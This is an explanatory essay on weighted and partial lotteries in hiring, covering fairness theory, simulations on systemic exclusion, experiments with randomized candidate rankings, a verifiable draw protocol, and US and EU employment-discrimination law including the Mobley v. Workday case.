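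A hospital hiring a surgeon also has to consider its patients, who would want it to use its best estimate of who will operate well. Broome's theory allows for this because it treats fairness as only one consideration among several. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) discusses a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that only a coin toss would be fair, but that you should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs fairness. The hospital could likewise accept that a lottery would be fairer and still decline to hold one.

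That defence is weak when the scores are close, because a lottery would then do the patients almost no harm. It is much stronger when the scores are far apart, which is also when Hooker and Piller think a lottery becomes unfair.

### What a losing ticket is worth

Ben may say that a 45 percent chance did nothing for him, since he lost. Critics have attacked Broome's description of a chance as "a sort of surrogate satisfaction" of a claim. The philosopher Tim Henning, whom Piller quotes, sees no relevant sense in which a chance of satisfaction can substitute for actual satisfaction. An older defence of lotteries is that they divide an indivisible good into equal chances. Piller thinks they divide it in name only, because after both people have received their chances, one of them also gets the whole good.

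Piller thinks Henning has misread Broome. The argument requires only that giving people equal chances be one relevant way of treating them equally, not that chances be valuable in themselves. On this reading, Ben got no part of the job and his claim remains unsatisfied, but he can't complain that the employer ignored it. Jain and colleagues adopt the reading that Piller rejects, describing a lottery chance as the next best thing to receiving the good, but their case for lotteries would also hold on Piller's reading.

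Another objection is that nobody can calculate the right weights. Piller attributes it to the philosophers James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood, who argue that measuring the strength of claims is almost impossible and that a lottery with the wrong weights is unfair. Piller answers that some claims are easy to measure, such as those based on hours worked. When only a range of weights is justified, one could pick a weight from it at random. Jain and colleagues add that any method of allocating scarce goods requires deciding what matters and how much.

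A sort and a weighted lottery differ more than the last reply suggests, because a sort uses only the order of the claims while a weighted lottery depends on their ratios. If an employer squares the scores of Ana, Ben and Cleo, their order stays the same, but their chances in the lottery change from 43, 36 and 21 percent to 51, 36 and 13 percent. Merit sampling avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the merits, but it requires the employer to know how uncertain those merits are.

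### Weighted and partial lotteries

Jain and colleagues turn Broome's theory into two conditions. Applicants with stronger claims must have a better chance, and every applicant with a claim must have some chance. A fixed sort with a cut-off fails both, since an applicant just below the cut-off has the same zero chance as one at the bottom. An equal lottery fails the first because it gives everyone the same chance.

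The basic lottery fills one place at a time, giving each remaining person a chance proportional to the strength of their claim. When Ana, Ben and Cleo compete for two interviews, it selects Ana 78 percent of the time, Ben 72 percent and Cleo 49 percent. The fixed sort would always select Ana and Ben.

They accept Hooker's point that a lottery should not decide between very unequal claims. If one patient has a 99 percent chance of surviving an operation and another has a 1 percent chance, the kidney should not be assigned by lottery. They therefore propose a *partial lottery*, which admits the clear leaders outright and draws lots among those near the cut-off. In their standard version, half of the places go to the strongest claims. The rest are drawn by lot from the next-ranked people, and the number of people in the draw equals the total number of places. An employer with 100 applicants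 and 20 interviews would interview the top ten and draw ten more from those ranked 11th to 30th. The 70 applicants ranked below them would have no chance of an interview.

In simulations with known claims, this version lowered expected utility, defined as the average chance that a selected person is a success, by less than 0.05 at every selection rate tested. Wider lotteries lowered it disproportionately more. The loss from a full weighted lottery also grew as places became scarcer, which matters for hiring because places are about as scarce as they can be when there is only one job.

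Some institutions already use lotteries. Jain and colleagues mention public schools, medical schools and the allocation of COVID-19 treatments. Medical schools are the most like employers, since they also care how well the people they select will perform. These lotteries show that the method can work when many qualified people compete for few places, but an employer filling one post has no group of clear leaders to admit first, so its partial lottery would be a draw among a few finalists.

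### More chance where the models disagree

A lottery near the cut-off treats every score as equally reliable. Jain and colleagues prefer to randomize more for people whose predictions vary more. They train 11 models, each on a random half of the training data. Anyone whom all 11 would select gets a place. A weighted lottery fills the remaining places, and each person's weight is the share of models that would select them, so someone whom no model would select has no chance. If eight of the models would select Ana and four would select Ben, Ana has twice Ben's weight.

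They tested this on Swiss unemployment records from 2003. The aim was to give scarce help, such as training, to people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. The data covered 78,294 people who had received no help, so the researchers could see what happened to everyone. Overall, 44 percent remained unemployed for a year or more. The table shows the percentage among those selected when there were places for a quarter of the people:

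| Type of model | Places filled by lottery | Fixed sort | Lottery by model disagreement | Lottery near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

With the random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, the programme could fill almost a third of its places by lottery and lose only 0.2 percentage points of precision, about 1 percent of the model's advantage over choosing people at random. With a single decision tree, whose predictions changed much more between training runs, the loss was 1.4 points. A lottery near the cut-off that filled the same number of places lowered precision by 4 points.

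The method randomizes only where more data or a better model might change the decision. If all 11 models give Ana a 0.55 chance of being suitable and the cut-off is 0.5, she gets a place outright, although she could easily turn out to be unsuitable. However, the method misses errors that all the models share. Jain and colleagues found one person whom every model wrongly scored very high and another whom every model wrongly scored very low.

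For such cases, they use a statistical test to flag people who are unlike most of the training data. Any places that would have gone to flagged people are assigned by an equal lottery among everyone flagged. In the Swiss data, this randomized only 1 to 3 percent of the places but lowered precision by 0.4 to 0.7 points. The random forest lost 0.4 points by randomizing 1 percent of its places, so each of those places became roughly 40 percentage points less likely to go to someone who would remain unemployed. The loss per place is this large because an equal lottery ignores the scores.

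Jain and colleagues suggest that a lottery may only appear to make selection worse, because the scores are uncertain. Their results don't support the strongest version of this claim, since the fixed sort had the highest precision in every comparison, although the loss from randomizing was small.

### Rejection by every employer

The case for lotteries changes when many employers judge the same people. Jain and colleagues use *systemic exclusion* to mean that every decision-maker rejects the same person, and they measure it as the share of people who get nothing from anyone. MIT News' *Study* (2024) gives the example of a deserving applicant who ranks last for every job because of how a shared model weighs answers on an online form.

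Suppose every employer receives the same applicants and interviews a quarter of them. The table shows the share of applicants who get no interview anywhere. For the partial lottery, it assumes that everyone in the draw has a half chance:

| Number of employers | Same fixed sort | Separate partial lotteries | Separate equal lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 66% | 42% |
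| 10 | 75% | 63% | 6% |

With a shared sort, adding employers makes no difference because they all interview the same people. The partial lottery helps applicants near the cut-off, but 62.5 percent of applicants never enter it at any employer, so it can reduce exclusion by at most a sixth. It would not help someone whom a shared model badly underrates.

Jain and colleagues ran a more detailed simulation in which each decision-maker had slightly different estimates of people's claims, and varied how many places and people the partial lottery covered. Giving up 2 percent of expected utility cut systemic exclusion by more than 20 percent when there were more than two decision-makers, places for a quarter of the people, and most claims near the average.

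These gains depend on a separate draw for each employer or job. If a vendor draws one random order and sends it to all ten employers, 75 percent of the applicants still get no interview. The same thing happens if the vendor seeds its random number generator with the applicant's identity alone, because each applicant then gets the same draw everywhere. The seed has to include the employer or the job as well.

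The gains also depend on how similar the employers' original rankings were. Three employers with unrelated fixed rankings would exclude only 42 percent of the applicants, the same as three separate equal lotteries. Jain and colleagues claim an improvement only where existing exclusion is high enough. They report that over 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring vendor, HireVue, as evidence that exclusion might be that high. Each company may have its own version of the vendor's model, and so its own ranking, but the versions could still make related mistakes.

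Recent tests of language models differ on how much the models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. In the 2026 résumé tests by Castleman and colleagues, however, only about an eighth of the errors were shared by more than half of the nine models. Employers might therefore reduce systemic exclusion without a lottery by using models from different companies, though the 2025 result suggests that the gain could be small. Using different models would also not help applicants whom nearly all of them misjudge.

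Human recruiters disagree with one another, so an applicant should be less likely to be rejected by all of them. Jain and colleagues don't consider this an adequate substitute for a deliberate lottery. In many settings, human biases concentrate bad outcomes on the same marginalized groups, and nothing ensures that the variation in recruiters' decisions matches the strength of applicants' claims.

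Three employers with 25 interviews each can interview the same 25 people or up to 75 different people, so separate lotteries can spread the interviews more widely. But if each employer has one job, they can hire at most three people. Even if they rank applicants identically, two of them will have to move down the list once the top applicant accepts the third employer's offer. A lottery can change who gets the three jobs, but it can't reduce the number of applicants left without one.

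Getting a first job can still matter for years because it makes the next one easier to get. Jain and colleagues call this *patterned inequality* and argue that repeated lotteries reduce it when people start with similar claims and early success brings a large enough advantage. A single lottery at the start would not be enough. If Ana wins a first job over Ben by a coin flip and later employers sort by experience, she will stay ahead of him just as if the first employer had chosen her outright.

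## Random orders in recruiting practice and employment law

A randomized ranking changes who gets interviewed only if recruiters respond to it, and recruiters also have their own preferences among applicants. An employer that uses one may also have to prove that the draw was not manipulated and defend the ranking under discrimination law.

### How people choose from a reordered list

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, paid 1,079 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, to act as employers. Each participant saw three lists of ten workers from the freelance site TaskRabbit and used one to fill a moving job, one for event staffing and one for shopping. Every list had seven men and three women, and participants picked four workers in order of preference. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to TaskRabbit's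 own order, a completely random order, or a re-ranked order that put the women in positions 2, 4 and 6. The table shows women's share of the choices:

| | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Re-ranked order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, first choice | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Moving, all four choices | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing, first choice | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Event staffing, all four choices | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
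| Shopping, first choice | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Shopping, all four choices | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

For moving jobs, a random order doubled women's share of first choices but raised their share of all four choices by only 4 percentage points. The order mostly affected which of the chosen workers came first, so it matters much more to an employer with one vacancy than to one that interviews four people.

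The workers' records limited how much re-ranking could raise women's share of the choices. In one list, the men had completed 306 tasks on average and the women 63. Re-ranking that list for moving jobs raised women's share of the four choices only from 16.5 to 18.4 percent. In another list, where almost nobody had completed any tasks, re-ranking raised their share from 11.9 to 21.6 percent.

Sühr and colleagues showed other participants the same lists with the genders swapped, to separate the effect of candidates' records from the effect of prejudice. When candidates for moving jobs were listed in random order, women got 22 percent of first choices, while men with the same records got 26 percent. For event staffing, women did slightly better than men with the same records. A random order can give women an equal share of the top positions without changing what an employer thinks of women as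 movers, so a fairer order does not necessarily produce fairer hires.

In about 12 percent of a sample of 100 longer written answers, participants said they had deliberately balanced men and women. A few said they had picked from the bottom of the list to give inexperienced workers a chance.

Position affected participants' choices even though they could see all ten workers without scrolling. One likely reason is that the researchers told every participant that an algorithm had ranked the workers partly by how likely they were to do the job well, which was false for those shown a random order. A site that told recruiters it had randomized the order might reduce the effect of position, and with it the benefit to applicants who had been moved up. The study did not test this, and its participants were not real employers and had little at stake. It also tested a completely random order, so it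 doesn't show how recruiters would respond to merit sampling.

### Showing possible ranks instead of drawing one

A site can also show recruiters how uncertain the order is and let them choose. *Humble AI in the real-world* (Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that does this with *rank sets*. A candidate's rank set is their row in a rank-probability table. The site displays these probabilities instead of drawing an order from them.

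The researchers could not inspect the hiring platform's scoring model, so they estimated its uncertainty by hiding random parts of each candidate's record and scoring the record again. This gave a range of scores for each candidate. They then drew repeatedly from these ranges to produce the rank-probability table.

The prototype sorts candidates by expected rank, which is the probability-weighted average of a candidate's possible positions. In the merit-sampling table, Ana, Ben and Cleo have expected ranks of 1.80, 1.95 and 2.25, so a recruiter can see how close the three candidates are. A second list contains the candidates whose positions are most uncertain, and the recruiter can choose how many to see.

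Nair and colleagues tested this on 16 real job listings, choosing 50 of 1,000 candidates to show for each. Based on the similarity figures they report, the 50 people chosen by expected rank included an average of only 14 of the 50 chosen by the ordinary score. The two lists shared 41 people for one job and none for another. Two lists of 50 drawn at random would share two or three people on average.

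This disagreement shows how much a shortlist can depend on the method, but not which shortlist is better. Hiding a key skill may lower a candidate's score even when nobody doubts that the candidate has it, so the method measures sensitivity to missing information more than uncertainty about job performance. In a simulation with a known true order, average ranks were closer to that order than single scores were. Averaging cancelled the simulated errors because they were random, but it can't remove a consistent bias.

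The team also showed the prototype to 30 recruiters, personnel specialists and policy makers, who were receptive to the idea. They said recruiters have little time for detailed reviews, which is a problem for a display that requires more thought. One participant warned that a separate list of uncertain candidates could make the uncertainty look like a fault in the candidates instead of the model. Rank sets also show the recruiter which pairs are close but still leave one candidate on top.

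### Random orders in actual hiring

No commercial hiring platform is publicly known to routinely order job applicants by lottery. The closest case among the platforms described earlier is Thumbtack, which swapped neighbouring professionals in its rankings to measure the effect of position rather than to treat them more fairly.

Platforms' disclosures about their rankings mostly concern scores and matching. TaskRabbit ranked the workers in the experiment by a relevance score. LinkedIn tested the re-ranking method that Sühr and colleagues used, which controls how many people from each group appear near the top but does not randomize the order. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes three features of Workday's software, which more than 11,500 organizations use. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well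 an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants. Each customer decides whether to switch them on.

The city of Chicago gave a firefighter exam to more than 26,000 people in 1995, then hired in random batches from those who scored at least 89 out of 100. According to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2014), the city hired more than 1,000 firefighters this way in eleven rounds.

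Philadelphia announced in 1989 that a computer would put everyone who passed its written police exam in random order. In *City of Philadelphia v. Fraternal Order of Police, Lodge No. 5* (1990), the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania upheld an order blocking the plan. The city argued that no persuasive study linked higher exam scores to better police work. The judges replied that the city was still using the exam to reject people, and that its charter required it to list candidates "in the order of their relative excellence". They expressed no view on whether random selection was a good policy.

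A candidate's position on such a list can decide who gets the job. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Hiring and Employment in Philadelphia City Government* (2018) reported that managers in the city government could consider only the two highest-ranked candidates for a vacancy. The 1990 ruling is based on the city's charter and regulations, so it doesn't bind private employers, but other public bodies may have similar merit rules.

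### A draw that outsiders can check

Replaying a draw from its seed doesn't prove that the draw was honest, because the employer might have tried several seeds and kept the one it liked.

Suppose an employer uses merit sampling to fill one interview slot, and Ana has a 44 percent chance, Ben 35 percent and Cleo 21 percent. A manager who favours Cleo can repeat the draw in private until her name comes up. This takes about five tries on average, and there is a 91 percent chance that it takes no more than ten. If the manager then saves only the seed that picked Cleo, an auditor who replays the draw will also get Cleo.

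The following protocol prevents this:

1. On Monday, the employer writes a file that gives Ana the numbers 1 to 44, Ben 45 to 79 and Cleo 80 to 100. The file also contains the scores, the rule that produced these chances and a long random password. The employer posts a cryptographic hash of the file in a public log, with one entry per vacancy. With this kind of hash, nobody can feasibly make a different file that produces the same code.
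2. The same entry states that the seed will come from the number that a named public randomness beacon publishes at noon on Friday. A beacon is a service that publishes new random numbers on a schedule.
3. At noon on Friday, the software combines the beacon's number with the vacancy number and converts the result to a whole number from 1 to 100. If the result is 52, Ben gets the interview.
4. The employer logs the result and gives the file to an auditor, who checks that it matches Monday's hash and repeats the calculation.

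The manager can't redraw, because the log fixes the time and source of the only valid number. The manager also can't widen Cleo's range after noon, because changing the file would change its hash. The password stops outsiders from guessing the scores and testing their guesses against the hash. The log must also allow only one entry per vacancy. Otherwise, a manager could post three different files and later reveal whichever one favoured Cleo.

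Applicants can check the draw too if the employer tells them their ranges afterward. They would then need an auditor only to confirm the scores, which the employer probably shouldn't publish.

The protocol proves that the draw followed the file, but not that the file was fair. The manager could raise Cleo's score before Monday, cancel the vacancy after an unwelcome result, or interview Ben and reject him. A log of cancellations and later hiring decisions would make the last two easier to notice.

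### Discrimination law in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. *Disparate treatment* means intentionally using one of these traits in an employment decision. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group. Such a practice is unlawful unless the employer shows that it is job-related and necessary. Even then, an applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

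In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. An executive order can't repeal the statute, and applicants can still sue.

Courts have questioned the use of strict rank order. Federal guidelines allow it if the employer can prove that higher scores are likely to mean better job performance, according to *Cuesta v. New York Office of Court Administration*. This proof matters when scores are close together, as in an earlier New York police case discussed in *Cuesta*, where two-thirds of the passing scores fell within four points of each other.

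*Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (Salem, Desai and Gupta, 2022) collects rulings that support treating close scores as ties. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, has said that an employer who can't justify rank order may choose at random from everyone who passed a properly set test, or from a suitable part of that group. Courts have also accepted *banding*, which treats scores within the test's margin of error as equal.

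In an example from Salem and colleagues, three candidates score 82, 68 and 67 on a test accurate to within 3 points, and the employer can interview two of them. It could interview the first candidate and draw lots between the other two, as in a partial lottery. The Second Circuit's reasoning supports this kind of draw more clearly than it supports merit sampling, which would sometimes put a clearly weaker candidate first. No court appears to have ruled on merit sampling, so extending these public-sector cases to a private employer's software is an inference.

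An employer that selects at random from applicants above a cut-off can still be liable if the cut-off is discriminatory. Chicago drew its firefighters at random from the top group, but the trial court found that the cut-off of 89 was not a useful measure of applicants' relative ability. Black applicants who had passed with lower scores sued for disparate impact and won (Justia, *Lewis v. City of Chicago*, 2011). The Supreme Court had held in 2010 that employers can face a claim whenever they use the results of such a test (SCOTUSblog, *Lewis v. City of Chicago*). An employer that draws repeatedly from a badly chosen pool may therefore create a new claim each time.

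A fair draw can also look discriminatory by chance. Under a 1978 federal guideline quoted in *Estimation of the Adverse Impact of a Police Promotion Examination*, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for ten interviews, and the employer draws ten at random from the top 40 scorers, 22 men and 18 women. Over many draws, women's selection rate is 82 percent of men's, which is above the threshold. But in half of single draws, women get four interviews or fewer, so their rate is at most 67 percent of men's. The guideline makes an exception for differences based on small numbers, so an employer would do better to defend the long-run rates and keep a record of every draw.

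The Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* suggests that an employer would take a legal risk by redrawing a lottery because too few women won. New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because 58 percent of white candidates passed the lieutenant's test, compared with 32 percent of Black and 20 percent of Hispanic candidates. The Court ruled that this was disparate treatment because the city had acted on the basis of race without strong evidence that the exam was unlawful. Redrawing a lottery because of the winners' race or sex looks similar, although no court seems to have decided such a case. The Monday-to-Friday protocol would help an employer show that it had not redrawn for that reason.

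Salem and colleagues argue that employers have more freedom when they design a screening system than when they change its results. They would sometimes let an employer give wider score ranges to groups on which its model has little data. This is legally riskier than an ordinary random draw, because a separate provision of Title VII forbids adjusting scores on employment-related tests or setting different cut-offs on the basis of race or sex, and a court might treat group-specific ranges as an adjustment. Equal-Opportunity Ranking faces the same objection because it uses group membership directly.

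Lotteries could also create legal risk for employers that don't use them, because applicants who sue over a fixed sort could propose a draw among near-equal candidates as the less discriminatory alternative. The argument would be strongest where the employer loses almost nothing by randomizing, as with scores of 0.501 and 0.499. This too is an inference from the statute.

### Audits in New York City and duties in the European Union

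New York City's Local Law 144 requires that an automated tool be independently audited for bias within the year before an employer uses it to screen candidates for jobs in the city. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

Under the city's rules, if a tool selects people, the auditor compares the share selected from each group. If it scores them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Neither measure shows candidates' positions in a ranking or how much exposure they get.

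Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The tool passes the audit with a perfect ratio of 1. If the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews the top 20, no woman gets an interview. A random draw after the scoring could give women some of those interviews, but it wouldn't change an audit of the scores. If the auditor treated the drawn shortlist as the tool's selection, the draw would affect the audit result. The rules don't mention lotteries, so either reading is possible.

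The EU's AI Act classifies software that targets job ads, filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Providers must manage risks, check their training data, design the software so that people can oversee it, and build in automatic logging. Employers must keep any logs they control for at least six months and tell applicants that they are using such a system. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2, 2027. The start date for employers depends on the final terms of that amendment.

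The Act neither requires nor bans random selection. A draw that is logged and can be replayed would fit its record-keeping duties, but an ordinary, unrecorded draw would make them harder to meet. Adding a lottery would probably not take a system out of the high-risk category, because the software would still evaluate candidates to set their chances. These are readings of the text that no court or regulator's decision yet supports.

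### *Mobley v. Workday*

The main American test of automated screening is a lawsuit by Derek Mobley and other applicants against Workday in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Mobley alleges that the company's tools can "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants and that they reproduce employers' biases. In May 2025, the court let people aged 40 and over join an age discrimination claim. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that, despite their different qualifications, the court found a common injury in being "denied the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates".

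That decision was preliminary. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that employers typically ask the court to break up such a group after the two sides have exchanged evidence, and the judge then examines it more closely. Workday made that request on November 10, 2026, after more than 15,000 people had joined. It also opposed a request to certify wider classes of applicants alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny reports that the court will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

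Workday argues that recruiters at each employer make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its features scored or ranked most of the people who joined. The TaskRabbit experiment weakens the first argument as a general point about rankings, because changing the order changed whom participants picked first, even though they made every choice themselves. The experiment did not examine how Workday's customers use the software.

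A random draw might not remove the alleged injury. If a model underrates older applicants, a lottery weighted by its scores gives them a smaller chance than they should have, so they are still not on equal footing. An equal draw among everyone who meets a valid minimum standard would be easier to defend, but the standard could disproportionately exclude older people, as Chicago's cut-off did with Black applicants.

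The record of a verifiable draw could settle the factual dispute about who was scored. It would show whether a particular applicant entered the draw, what chance they had, and whether the employer followed the result. A vendor that expects lawsuits may see the record as a risk, because it would help applicants as readily as the company.

### Giving reasons to a rejected applicant

Private employers in the United States generally don't have to explain a rejection, but an employer facing a disparate-treatment claim must usually offer a legitimate reason for it. An honest draw that ignores race, sex and age should count as one, but it explains only part of the decision, so the employer must also justify the chances it assigned. From October 1, 2026, Connecticut bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills. By the same logic, a random draw would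 be a poor defence there if the scores were biased.

Under the EU's AI Act, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask for the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. To answer Cleo completely, the employer would tell her that, based on work history and test results, she had a 21 percent chance of the interview, Ana had 44 percent and Ben had 35 percent, and that the number drawn on Friday was 52, which fell in Ben's range. With a fixed sort, the employer would tell her only that Ana scored 0.6 and she scored 0.3.

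The lottery is harder to explain to Ana, who had the highest score and lost to Ben. The employer can tell her that it could not reliably distinguish her from Ben, but only if it has evidence of how uncertain its scores are. It should also tell applicants about the draw beforehand, since an applicant who first hears of it in a rejection letter has little reason to believe it took place.
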